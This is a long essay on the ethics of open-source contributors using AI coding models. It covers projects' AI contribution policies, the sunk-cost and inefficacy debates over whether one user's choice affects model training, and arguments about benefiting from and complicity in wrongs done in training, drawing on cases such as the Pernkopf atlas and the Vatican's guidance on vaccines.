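Servo, a project to build a web browser engine, bans AI-generated contributions. Its maintainers worry about unreliable code and the burden on reviewers, but also mention the energy and water that AI needs and the "heavily exploited workers" behind it. They do not want to perpetuate these harms "even if only indirectly". The *AI Policy* of postmarketOS, an operating system for phones, raises much the same objections and adds the lack of consent from authors, but it only advises strongly against using the tools.

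Under GCC's *AI Policy*, the maintainers of the GNU Compiler Collection decline any "legally significant" contribution that includes or derives from a model's output. Contributions of roughly 15 lines or more count as legally significant, according to lechynte.srht.site's *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026). Contributors may still use models for research, debugging and finding bugs, and the maintainers make an exception for test cases. They give no environmental or labour reasons in the policy, which they will review by the start of 2027.

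The Rust project allows some AI-written code in the programming language's main repository. Its *LLM Usage Policy* requires that a reviewer agree in advance to look at the code, and that the code be well tested and unlikely to break the language's safety guarantees. If more than half of the changes accepted in a six-week period are AI-written, the project stops accepting AI-written changes until the share falls.

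In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, Nelson (2026) explains that the rules are meant to protect reviewers and the community. A polished contribution used to suggest that the contributor had put in effort and might stay to help, but now it may not indicate either. The repository already had 1,281 proposed changes waiting, and some contributors were pasting reviewers' questions into a model and pasting back its answers.

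The policy acknowledges that many members think AI does so much harm to society and the climate that no use is acceptable. Members could not agree on this, so the project based its rules on values they share. The ground rules for discussing the draft, quoted in the blog post *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (2026), barred comments on AI's environmental impact, its long-term social or economic impact and the copyright status of its output. Nelson's reasons therefore do not show that Rust's developers are indifferent to the harm done by training.

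### Does any project treat open models differently?

Lucas Nussbaum considered this distinction in a message to the Debian mailing list in February 2026, while Debian was preparing its vote. Nussbaum described tools ranging from Claude Code, whose program, service and model are all proprietary, to an open-source agent running an open-weight model such as Mistral's Devstral 2. But Nussbaum doubted that the vote needed to distinguish between them, and reported that none of the projects with similar policies had done so.

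This is still mostly true. None of the eight proposals in August allowed open models while forbidding closed ones. Haber's text does forbid contributors to give confidential information to third-party AI services without authorisation, and people who run a model on their own machine can easily comply. But that rule concerns privacy, not how the model was trained.

Some bans explicitly include open-weight models. Open Source Says No, a catalogue that listed 22 projects with bans in November 2026, quotes the policies of QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, and the game Veloren. Both policies name Meta's Llama alongside ChatGPT and Copilot.

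JupyterHub, which gives groups access to shared computing notebooks, comes closer to making the distinction. Its *Generative AI/LLM Contribution Policy* calls the models of the commercial AI industry "particularly destructive", because companies train them without credit or consent and the models use so much energy and water. But the policy applies the same rules to contributors whether they use Comma v0.1 or Claude.

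Open edX, an online learning platform, does discriminate between models, but mostly against open ones. *Open edX AI Contribution Policy*, by sarina, allows contributors to use only tools from Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google, on the grounds that these have a good enough reputation for "proper training". A contributor, arunmozhi, asked for Qwen 3.6, DeepSeek V4 and Google's Gemma 4 to be added, though the list arguably covers Gemma 4 already. The project's steward replied that output from a model trained in breach of software licences could cause legal problems for the platform's users.

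The worry about provenance is reasonable, but it is an odd reason to prefer companies that do not publish their training data. A participant in OpenCraft's *Adopt the Open edX AI policy?* reported a more practical reason, that the approved companies offer guarantees in case somebody sues over their models' output. Open models that anyone can download usually come without such a guarantee. arunmozhi's thread ended with somebody still asking whether there had been a decision.

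Other projects have left room for a better model. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) forbids AI-assisted contributions to the operating system, but Gentoo's council can reconsider if someone finds a tool without "copyright, ethical and quality concerns". Comma might satisfy the council on copyright, but almost certainly not on quality. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, makes better models a priority. Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* urges people with the right skills to build models that are friendlier to free software. In the meantime, the Conservancy accepts proprietary models as a "strategic compromise" when they greatly speed up work on free software. It defers to other experts on the environment.

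So few projects make the distinction for good reasons. Reviewers have to check for bad code whichever model wrote it, and they cannot tell which model did. arunmozhi makes the second point against Open edX's list. That point is not decisive, because many projects already trust contributors to say whether they used AI, and could ask them to name the model too.

### Glaser's rule

In Debian's 2025 debate, Thorsten Glaser drafted a proposal under which the choice of model would matter a great deal. Its latest version, in *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), states that work produced with a generative model "can at most be as free as the model itself".

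For a model to count as free and enter Debian's main archive, all the works used in training would have to be available and under free licences, and the training software would have to be in Debian. Repeating the training would also have to produce effectively the same model. If a model's makers had ignored the licences on their training data, Debian could not distribute it even in its non-free section. Glaser also asks people not to obtain training material unethically and to consider the ecological impact of training and using models.

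Glaser argues that a model's output derives from its training data, comparing a model to lossy compression and noting that researchers have extracted recognisable training text from ChatGPT. The extracted text shows that some output copies the training data, but not that all of it does. Glaser (2026) made a narrower legal argument when resubmitting the rule in February. European copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, which Glaser thinks covers training a model to analyse data, but not using a model to produce new work.

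Ansgar (2026) objected that the rule would exclude the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and the compiler project LLVM from Debian, along with everything that depends on them, and asked how Glaser planned to deal with this. Debian cannot adopt such a rule because it is built on Linux. Glaser's rule was not among the eight options in August, but Glaser seconded Geiger's ban, which avoids the problem by exempting software that Debian takes from other projects.

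Debian could limit Glaser's rule in the same way, to work that people do directly for Debian. The rule would then give contributors a reason to choose a model trained on openly licensed data, which no project's policy has done yet. For now, though, it would amount to a ban on coding agents, because the model that comes closest to qualifying is Comma.

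## Does one developer's choice of model make any difference?

A developer who downloads Olmo 3 today adds nothing to the 12.3 GWh that Ai2 has already used. Defenders of open models often rely on this fact. They treat training as a sunk cost, meaning a cost that no later decision can undo. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The maker has finished training the model.
2. Nothing anyone does now can change what that training cost programmers, data workers or the environment.
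3. Downloading or running a copy does not lead anyone to train another model.
4. An act that neither changes a past cost nor brings about a new one causes none of the costs of training.
5. Therefore, using the model causes none of the costs of training.

The first two premises are hard to deny, except that some of the harm from using people's data can recur long after training has ended. The model may respond to the developer's prompt by reproducing somebody's distinctive function and leave out the author's notice.

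The main dispute is over the third premise. A single download will almost certainly not lead to another training run, but ten million might. Philosophers have argued for decades about acts like this, which seem harmless individually but cause harm when many people do them. Their usual examples are driving and eating chicken.

### Sunday drives and supermarket chickens

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) found no defensible moral principle that obliges individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. His main example is driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. One drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, which would be just as bad without it. He accepts that skipping the drive may be morally better, but argues that our real obligation is "to get governments to do their job" (quoted in Freiman 2024). *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong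 2018) defends the same view for "reasonable amounts" of emissions. On this view, a developer could use any model and campaign for better laws on training instead.

The best-known reply is that a small chance of doing a lot of harm can matter as much as the certainty of doing a little. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 leads the butcher to order another crate. A customer who cannot tell which purchase that will be has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is one chicken's suffering. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a bigger crate makes the chance smaller and the harm larger in the same proportion. Peter Singer argued in 1980 that a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds is as good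 as the certainty of sparing ten.

Kagan then refines the example, because the butcher's order depends on the day's total and not on anyone's place in the queue. If customers buy 67 chickens, the butcher orders two crates and would have done so without any one of those purchases. If they buy 75, the butcher orders three crates but would have ordered two if any one customer had not bought a chicken. Kagan concedes that somebody who knew for certain that the total would be 67 could buy a chicken without any expected harm.

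Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often know enough to be in nearly that position. In his example, Richard sells between 14,000 and 16,000 paper T-shirts a month. He prints 20,000 each month and would print 25,000 only if sales passed 18,000. One customer could trigger another 5,000 shirts, but the chance is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains work like this, because wholesalers and shops keep enough slack to absorb a single purchase.

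Nefsky (2018) agrees in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, and adds that a company can respond to weak sales by marketing or finding new customers instead of producing less. An executive at a large agricultural company told Nefsky that the company had not cut wheat production after gluten-free diets caused a "5% hit in the market".

In reply, McMullen and Halteman (*Against Inefficacy Objections*, 2018) accept that the answer depends on how a particular market works, but think Budolfson has misjudged this one. A voter in a safe seat can tell from polls and past results that the election will not be close, whereas shoppers may know that supermarkets waste food but can't tell from this how near the shop is to ordering another crate. Chicken farmers also have thin profit margins, so when prices fall, the weakest lose contracts or leave the business within about a year.

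Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept that a buyer's chance of triggering an order of a given size can be above or below Kagan's figure, but they argue from the total effect of many purchases. An empirical estimate suggests that if people bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The expected effects of the million purchases must add up to 760,000, so they cannot all be close to zero. Unless a shopper has reason to think their own purchase is unusually ineffective, they should expect it to add roughly three quarters of a chicken.

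This seems to me the best argument in the exchange, because it doesn't require anyone to know where the thresholds are. It also answers Budolfson's claim that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much electricity power stations generate. If that were right, running a model on a laptop would have essentially no expected effect either. But a million laptops do increase generation, and usually nothing distinguishes any one of them from the rest.

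The argument requires evidence that a large change in demand has a large effect. That evidence exists for chickens, but nobody seems to have produced a comparable estimate for downloads of AI models.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a maker trains one extra model for every 100,000 people who use its current one, and each extra model takes 10 GWh to develop. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A developer who doesn't know how many people already use the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the user who triggers another one. The expected extra training energy is therefore 10 GWh divided by 100,000, or 100 kWh. If running the model takes 50 kWh a year, that is twice the energy of a year's use.

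Now suppose the developer learns the maker's forecast of how many other users there will be. The errors in such forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2,000, so the true number falls within 2,000 of the forecast about two thirds of the time.

| Forecast of other users | Chance of being decisive | Expected extra training energy |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 1 in 100,000 | 100 kWh |
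| 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 kWh |
| 104,000 | 1 in 37,000 | 270 kWh |
| 106,000 | 1 in 450,000 | 22 kWh |
| 110,000 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 0.007 kWh |

The maker and its policy are the same in every row, but the expected energy varies by a factor of more than 200,000. The last row is like Richard's T-shirts, so a developer in that position can ignore the effect on training. In the second row, the developer's choice matters far more than Kagan's reasoning suggests.

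Few developers know a maker's forecasts or thresholds. If they therefore treat every forecast as equally likely, the average over all of them is again 100 kWh, which is Kagan's figure. Budolfson could answer that companies plan their budgets to stay well away from thresholds. That may be true, but it needs evidence about the particular company.

The result also depends on how much user numbers affect decisions to train new models. If the maker would train nine in ten of the extra models anyway, the 100 kWh falls to 10 kWh. If investors or governments would fund new models regardless of how many people use the old one, it falls to almost nothing. The same reasoning applies to labour and data, since each extra model may also involve more badly paid labelling and more copied code.

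### Four ways that use could lead to more training

**Payment** is the most direct way a developer's choice can make a difference. Someone who pays $100 a month for a closed coding service gives its maker $1,200 a year, and if the company spends a quarter of any extra revenue on new models, $300 of that goes towards training. One subscription could still matter to a company that has raised a lot from investors, because investors look at revenue too. If a million such customers left, the company would lose $1.2 billion a year and would probably train less. By the reasoning of Isaacs and colleagues, a typical subscriber should then expect to have an average share of that effect.

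Download counts and reputation could matter for open models, which bring in little money directly. Hugging Face displays a download count for each model it hosts, based on requests for certain files. One download is a very weak signal, and an automated system that fetches the same model every night can add more to the count than a human user does. But a developer who writes a popular guide to a model, or makes it the default in a widely used tool, may bring in thousands of users. Nefsky warns against relying on this kind of influence to explain why everybody should choose carefully, since most people's choices go unnoticed. For the few developers who have a following, this influence is probably their largest effect.

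**Usage data** is valuable because a coding session records which suggestions the developer kept and which failed. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from consumer accounts unless users opted out, but not on those from business accounts. A developer who opts out withholds most of this data but still pays for the service. Sessions with a local model stay on the developer's machine, but if the resulting code goes on GitHub, a company may train a later model on it. The same is true of code written by hand. It is also unclear how often such data leads a company to do more training rather than get better results from training it would have done anyway.

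**Hardware demand** is the one way a local model can have a worse effect than a hosted one. A developer who buys a powerful graphics card to run a model adds to demand for chips, while one who uses a shared service needs only a small part of a machine. When chips are scarce, an extra buyer mostly pushes up the price, and another buyer goes without. If that other buyer is an AI laboratory, the purchase could even reduce training slightly for a while. Over several years, though, high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, and laboratories can buy the extra chips.

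Indirect links between markets are often very weak. McMullen and Halteman calculate that paying a $100 phone bill leads to about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs, because the phone company's workers spend some of their wages on them. The link between graphics cards and training is probably stronger, because the same chip factories supply both, but it is still much weaker than the effect of paying a laboratory directly.

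The three usual ways of getting help from a model differ on all four channels:

| | Paid closed service | Open model on a hosted service | Private local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Goes to the maker | Goes to the host, which may pay the maker nothing | None |
| Reputation | Adds to the maker's customer numbers | May count in the host's published figures | At most a few downloads |
| Usage data | May go to the maker, depending on the account and settings | Depends on the host's terms | None, unless the developer shares it |
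| Hardware demand | Part of a shared machine | Part of a shared machine | None if the developer already owns the machine, otherwise a whole one |

Using a hosted open model is more like using a closed service if the host also made the model. Alibaba, for example, sells access to its Qwen models through its cloud business, so a developer who uses Qwen there pays the company that trained it. If the developer uses the same weights on an independent host, Alibaba gains little except reputation.

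### Do makers of open models respond to adoption?

Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. Such publicity suggests that download counts help a company attract customers, staff or investors, but it does not show that they determine what the company trains next. The downloads also did not commit Meta to open releases. Four months later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

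Nonprofit and public projects depend on grants and on donated computing. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. The popularity of Ai2's earlier models may have helped it win the award, but the award alone doesn't show this, and it is even weaker evidence that a few thousand more downloads would have changed the amount. Governments also fund models for reasons that have little to do with how many programmers use them, such as wanting a national alternative to American and Chinese companies.

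This evidence is thin, and it fits with adoption having either a moderate effect or almost none. Better evidence would show how an open-model maker's budget changed after an unexpected rise or fall in use, when nothing else about the project had changed. Without that, any precise estimate of a download's effect is a guess.

Causal separation therefore holds in a limited form. Using a finished model adds nothing to the energy, labour or copying that went into training it. It also adds very little to future training if the developer runs a private copy on a machine they already own, pays nobody for it and doesn't promote it. It adds nothing to future training if the maker has gone out of business, as in the bankruptcy example at the start. The sunk-cost argument fails at its third premise for a paying customer of a closed service, because their payments help to fund the next model, even though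 one subscription is unlikely to decide whether the company trains it.

### Choosing a model in order to reward its maker

Using a model can also encourage good practice, if use affects how developers build models at all. A developer might pick Comma v0.1 over Qwen in the hope that funders will notice demand for models trained on openly licensed data. One more user may matter more to a small project than to a large company, because the small project has fewer users.

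Choosing a small, carefully sourced model can also increase energy use. Suppose a funder pays for a new 1 GWh model for every 2,000 users of such a model. Each user's expected contribution to training energy is then 500 kWh, five times as much as in the earlier example, although the new model takes only a tenth as much energy to train. The data may be better, but training the new model uses extra electricity. The choice lowers total energy use only if the new model replaces a more wasteful one, or if users leave a service whose maker would otherwise have trained more.

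Some developers will doubt that their choice could change any funder's decision. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, argues that they may still have a reason to choose well, because an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. Many voters in large elections think their vote helps a candidate win, without expecting it to decide the result.

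Under the theory, as Asker (2023) sets it out in *The problem of collective impact*, an act can help bring about an outcome only if it is possible both that the outcome will occur partly because enough people act and that it will fail to occur partly because too few do. Passengers who bail out a sinking ship are not helping, in this sense, if infallible pumps are about to start. Likewise, downloading Comma does not help fund a successor if a government has already guaranteed the money. It could help if the funding is undecided and the level of interest might affect it.

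In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo objects to Nefsky's theory with a case in which 10,000 people are intensely thirsty in a desert and each donated pint of water gives each of them one extra drop. The theory gives a donor a reason to add a pint when the other 9,999 potential donors are people. Fanciullo asks why that reason should disappear if the others are machines, each as likely to release a pint as a person would be. If what matters is the effect of the donor's own pint, it shouldn't matter who or what supplies the rest. The case is relevant to software because automated systems account for some of the downloads that a funder might look at.

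Asker argues that the theory also fails tests that Nefsky sets for rival theories. One test is that the reason to act must outweigh a little extra pleasure or convenience. For a professional programmer, giving up a capable coding agent for Comma is much more than a small inconvenience, so even a fairly strong reason to help might not outweigh it.

Nefsky's account of the duty is more forgiving than that choice suggests. It is what Kant called an imperfect obligation, which people meet by acting well often enough over time, not on every occasion. Debian's unsuccessful climate statement similarly encouraged contributors to avoid models where practical. Schwarz (2025), in *The Inefficacy Objection and New Ethical Veganism*, makes the related proposal that being vegan is morally good but not necessarily obligatory. A developer who took this approach could use a better-sourced model for simple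 completions, where it is good enough, and keep the stronger one for work that needs it.

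## Can it be wrong to benefit from training that others did badly?

Suppose a developer runs a copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models on a laptop they already own, pays nobody for it, never mentions it in public, and has no effect on anyone's decision to train models. Some people think this use is still morally objectionable. An AI critic writing on the National Education Policy Center's website lists objections that apply even when someone's use displaces no paid work, including that the system still relies on stolen art and on data workers in terrible conditions.

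The objection assumes that training wronged somebody. Goetze (2024) argues in *AI Art is Theft* that image generators involve an unethical theft of artists' labour, and that many other AI applications probably do too. Most people seem to agree, at least about consent. In the survey reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners opposed training on copyrighted work without its owners' explicit consent.

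The question assumes that the training was wrong. *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of British Columbia, rejects that premise for data and the environment. It says that copyright itself does significant harm and that using electricity is not harmful in itself. The premise is easiest to defend for labour, given the pay and conditions of data workers in Kenya. The question does not arise for someone who thinks that training wronged nobody.

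### What beneficiaries owe to victims

In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, the philosopher Daniel Butt imagines an island with four farmers. One secretly diverts an underground river to steal two neighbours' water, but botches the job, so that one neighbour gets a double harvest and the other gets nothing. The culprit dies, and the ruined farmer will starve without help. The fourth farmer works much harder than the rest and has the most food to spare. Butt thinks the neighbour with the double harvest should compensate the ruined farmer, because the surplus came from the victim's loss.

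Butt reasons that people who condemn an injustice are committed to undoing its effects. If they refuse to give up what it brought them, "the refusal undermines the condemnation". The duty to make amends normally falls first on the wrongdoer, and beneficiaries never have to give up so much that they end up worse off than if the wrong had not happened.

Robert Fullinwider objected to this kind of duty with an example. While a man is on holiday, his neighbour's enemy tricks a construction crew into repaving the man's driveway instead of the neighbour's. Fullinwider thinks the man owes his neighbour nothing, since he never chose the benefit. Butt replies that the man need not pay the full £500, but if he would gladly have paid £200 for the work, he can give his neighbour £200 and be no worse off.

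Developers download open models deliberately, so Fullinwider's defence would not help them much. He conceded that people who benefit "knowingly and voluntarily" may be less than innocent, and that it may be fitting for them to bear some of the cost.

Avia Pasternak goes further. Unterreiner explains in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* that Pasternak thinks people have a duty not to benefit from wrongs done to others, and that those who choose to benefit may owe the victims more than they gained. Pasternak's example is a company that knowingly buys from a factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights. But the company pays the factory, which gives the bosses a reason to continue, so the example is weaker evidence about the private copy than it would be if the company had found the goods in an abandoned warehouse.

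Unterreiner thinks the duty Pasternak describes is too broad, because it would condemn a newspaper that gains readers by opposing an unjust president. Unterreiner instead holds that benefiting is wrong only when people accept the benefit voluntarily and aim mainly to use the injustice for their own advantage. A volunteer who uses Qwen to fix security bugs in a shared library would then be easier to defend than a company that uses it to cut its wage bill. This distinction is attractive, though many developers have both kinds of motive.

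Other critics doubt that benefiting from a wrong is enough to create any special duty. Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, describe a man who ducks into a café to escape a terrorist's bomb and meets a stranger there, and the two build a lucrative business together. Both benefit from the bombing, but it would be strange to say that they owe its victims a share of the profits. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) similarly concludes that innocent beneficiaries have a strong duty to give up their gains only when other factors are present.

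For Barry and Wiens, the extra factor is that keeping the benefit sustains the harm. This can happen in two ways. Someone may hold property or money to which the victim still has a claim, such as a stolen car given to them by the thief. Or someone may gain an advantage from a practice that violates other people's claims against it. Their example is a law firm that makes it harder for women to win promotion. An individual woman might not have a claim to a specific job, but the men who were promoted still owe the women something until the firm compensates the women or the men work to reform the firm.

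The law firm is a better analogy than the stolen car, because a programmer whose code Alibaba copied has no obvious claim to the weights on somebody's laptop. If companies wrong programmers by training on their code without asking, the developer benefits from that practice while the programmers' claims remain unresolved. Barry and Wiens write only about innocent beneficiaries, but a developer who knows how the model was made can hardly owe less than they do.

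### How much, and to whom?

Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, discuss a man who learns at 50 that his father bribed Harvard to admit him. He cannot give back the education, so they suggest that he give up the amount of money it was worth to him. If that is $100,000 and he is only 30% sure about the bribe, he could give $30,000. He must still give up the money if he doesn't know which of 1,000 rejected applicants would have had his place. When several people benefited and several lost out, the beneficiaries can pay into a common fund.

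For example, suppose Qwen is worth $600 a year to the developer, and a model trained without wronging anyone would have been worth $500. The gain from the wrong is then $100. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that Alibaba did wrong, $50 a year would be about right.

The result depends heavily on the $500. Obeying websites' opt-outs seems to make models only slightly worse, so the developer probably gains almost nothing from training that ignored them and, by Butt's measure, owes almost nothing. Barry and Wiens would be less lenient. They argue that if a third party's bribe wins a firm a contract, the losing bidders have a complaint even if the firm would have won anyway. This seems right, but it isn't obvious how much authors whose work was used would then be owed.

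Who should get the money is also disputed. Critics say it doesn't matter that a beneficiary's gain and a victim's loss came from the same injustice, so the developer might as well give the $50 to whoever needs it most. Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, replies that corrective justice can give beneficiaries an extra reason to help the victims of that particular injustice. Both views may support paying a Kenyan data worker who earns a few dollars a day, but only Duus-Otterström's could favour a well-paid programmer in California whose repository Alibaba copied.

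### Complicity without making a difference

In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) hold that complicity requires a contribution that causes, or could cause, someone else's wrong. They count involvement with no causal effect, such as pardoning a wrong that is entirely in the past, as less than complicity. Many people say that anyone who uses a model is complicit in the wrongs done in training it, but by this definition, using a private copy does not make someone complicit.

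Christopher Kutz gives a wider account in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* (2000). He points out that if people answer only for the difference they make, nobody may answer for harms that large groups cause. He therefore proposes that those who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make. According to the blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, people who took part in the bombing of Dresden may have had no effect on how many civilians died, but they have a moral connection to the deaths that someone at home in Iowa does not.

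In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer describes two of Kutz's examples. An engineer designs control modules for a company that may be using them in land mines. Miriam, a pacifist, does research in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. Both might say that they only do their small job, but Kutz replies that the job makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer thinks this reply relies too much on psychology, since some people can comfortably believe such excuses. She proposes asking instead whether the excuse is coherent given what the person's professional role requires.

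Either version would apply to a programmer at Alibaba who only writes the software that removes duplicates from the training data, and to an outside volunteer who improves that software for Alibaba's next model. Neither applies to the developer with the private copy. Kutz's simplest case of acting together is a picnic for which one friend buys the wine and another the cheese. The developer is more like a stranger who finds the leftovers. Lawson (2013) extends Kutz's principle from people who intentionally take part in a collective harm to people who knowingly do, but the developer took no part in the training.

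Lepora and Goodin's account is more useful for comparing the people who handle a model after its release. They grade a contribution by how essential it was, how close it came to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether it could be reversed, when it happened and whether the person helped with the plan. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarises their account in a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

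Responsibility depends on whether people acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew it was wrong. Someone acting at gunpoint scores 0 and bears no blame. The table applies the formula to four people or companies, all acting freely and with full knowledge, so each has a responsibility of 1. The other numbers, including the 0.8 for the badness of the maker's conduct, are invented.

| | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
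|---|---|---|---|
| Host that sells access to the model | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuner who publishes an improved version | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Private user | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private user who wants companies to keep copying code | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The table omits the company that trained the model because that company is the wrongdoer rather than an accomplice. Some makers are both. Ai2 is responsible for how it collected Olmo 3's data, and is at most an accomplice to whatever Alibaba did to build the models that generated some of that data. Hosts and fine-tuners can contribute only to the maker's future conduct, since the training is over. The host scores higher because it brings the maker customers every month, but a fine-tuner whose version became very popular could easily score higher than the host.

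The last row shows a problem with the formula: it assigns the most blame to someone who has done nothing except approve of the wrong, although Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity requires a contribution. Approving of a wrong may be a fault, but it is a different fault from complicity, and people can approve without ever using a model.

### Refusal and clean hands

Some developers refuse on principle to use models. Balaam (2025), in *Why I Don't Use AI*, cites environmental damage, the exploitation of low-paid workers and the unfair use of people's creative work, along with the models' errors. Developers who refuse publicly tell other people that something is wrong. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Hill argued that people can have good reason to dissociate themselves from an injustice even when protest will not stop it.

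Refusing in private sends no message to anyone, so the reason for it has to be the person's own integrity. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought it was a mistake to treat George's convictions as just one more factor in weighing the consequences. A programmer who has released everything under copyleft licences for twenty years, so that others would have to share what they built from it, might feel about using Qwen as George does about the job. That gives the programmer a strong reason to refuse, but a colleague who never cared about licences has much less reason to.

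Refusing to use a model can also be an act of solidarity, depending on what the victims want. A developer who gives up coding models but ignores Kenyan data workers' demands for better pay and conditions is not really supporting them.

Critics say that people who refuse to use AI care more about their own moral purity than about helping anyone. A columnist quoted by Big Medium tells readers that they "won't be refused entry to heaven" for asking Claude to organise some data, and urges them to join climate or labour groups instead. *Make AI boring again* calls abstaining "unilateral disarmament" and argues that technology workers should become experts and help shape the technology.

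This is a fair criticism of anyone who only abstains, but people can also campaign. *Against Vibes Part 2* describes largely refusing to pay for AI, apart from $10 spent on experiments, while also trying to restrict its use at the university. The criticism has more force when the refusal harms somebody else. If a volunteer maintainer leaves a security hole open for a month because they will not use a model to find it, their principles put the people who rely on the software at risk.

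### The Pernkopf atlas

Doctors have faced a much graver version of this question. Eduard Pernkopf, an Austrian anatomist and committed Nazi, became dean of the University of Vienna's medical faculty in 1938. His anatomical atlas is famous for its detailed paintings, and some of the artists added swastikas or SS symbols to their signatures. In the 1990s two doctors, Howard Israel and William Seidelman, pressed for an investigation. The university's inquiry found that its anatomy institute had received the bodies of at least 1,377 people the Nazi state had executed, and that the artists had probably painted some of them. The university sent libraries a notice about this to insert in their copies.

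The atlas went out of print, but some surgeons still use it because its pictures of small nerves are so good. In 2014 Susan Mackinnon, an American nerve surgeon, used it during an operation to find the nerve causing severe pain in a patient's leg. She and her colleagues later asked for ethical advice. Joseph Polak, a rabbi and Holocaust survivor, replied in what became known as the Vienna Protocol of 2017. He concluded that surgeons may use the pictures to save life or relieve serious suffering, provided they disclose exactly what the pictures are, so that the dead receive some of the dignity owed to them. In a survey of nerve surgeons that the BBC reported in 2019, 69% were comfortable using the atlas once they knew its history, and 15% were not.

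Opening the atlas causes no further executions, so this precedent is close to the assumption about the private copy. It suggests that people can owe something to victims even when their use changes nothing, and that they can sometimes meet that obligation and still use the work. It also suggests that the reason for use matters, and a surgeon looking for a nerve has a better reason than a developer who wants to save an hour.

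The wrong done here is far smaller. The Nazi state murdered the people in the pictures, while most of the people whose code trained a model lost nothing they would notice. More of the wrong in model training can also still be put right, because most of the programmers and data workers, unlike the murdered people, are alive and could be asked for permission or compensated. Above all, the regime that supplied the bodies fell in 1945, but companies are still copying code and hiring data workers on poor terms.

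### The Vatican on vaccines

Manufacturers grow some vaccines, including the usual one against rubella, in cells descended from tissue that scientists took from two aborted foetuses in the 1960s. Laboratories can multiply the cells from frozen stocks, so the vaccines require no further abortions. The Catholic Church, which regards abortion as a grave wrong, has had to decide whether its members may use these vaccines.

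Catholic moral theology distinguishes formal cooperation, which shares the wrongdoer's intention and is always wrong, from material cooperation, which does not share it. Material cooperation can be acceptable if it is remote enough from the wrong and the reason for it is serious enough. In 2005 the Pontifical Academy for Life applied this distinction to vaccines made using cells derived from aborted fetuses. It judged that parents who vaccinate their children with them cooperate only very remotely in the abortions. It said parents may use such a vaccine if there is no good alternative and refusing would put children or pregnant women at serious risk, but that they should also press governments and manufacturers for alternatives.

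*Dignitas Personae*, a Vatican instruction from 2008, added that those who decide to use the cells in a company are more responsible than people who have no say. It also told researchers to refuse such material even if they had no connection with the abortion, partly to avoid seeming to accept it. In 2020 the Vatican approved Covid-19 vaccines on similar terms, stating that receiving one is not an endorsement of abortion. American bishops then advised Catholics who had a choice to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine rather than Johnson & Johnson's. The makers of the first two had used such cells only in testing, while Johnson & Johnson used them in production.

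A model's weights resemble a cell line in that people can copy them forever without repeating what it took to make them. Under the guidance, a developer with a private copy would be much like a parent, and a company that distils Qwen into a new product would be more like a researcher or manufacturer. Developers should also use a better-sourced model, such as Comma v0.1, wherever it is good enough. Otherwise, they would still need a serious reason to use Qwen, and convenience is a much less serious reason than protecting a child from disease.

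Vaccines and models differ most in whether the practice continues. Vaccine makers can use the same old cells for decades, while model makers collect new code and commission new human work for each generation of models. A developer's copy of a model may be as remote from the original training as a vaccine is from an abortion in the 1960s, but accepting it looks more like accepting something companies are still doing.

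### What would the developer have to do?

The arguments lead to different duties. Only Pasternak's duty not to benefit clearly requires the developer to abstain, though the integrity argument requires it of some people. Butt's argument does not, because a farmer with a double harvest can eat some of it and share the rest.

Disclosure was the main condition for using Pernkopf's atlas, but *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026) says that disclosing the use of a model signals endorsement, while hiding it would deceive people. The notice in the atlas avoids signalling endorsement because it informs readers about the victims. A developer's note that reads "written with AI assistance" gives no such information. It would come closer to the atlas's notice if it named the model and stated that the model's maker has not disclosed whose code it used.

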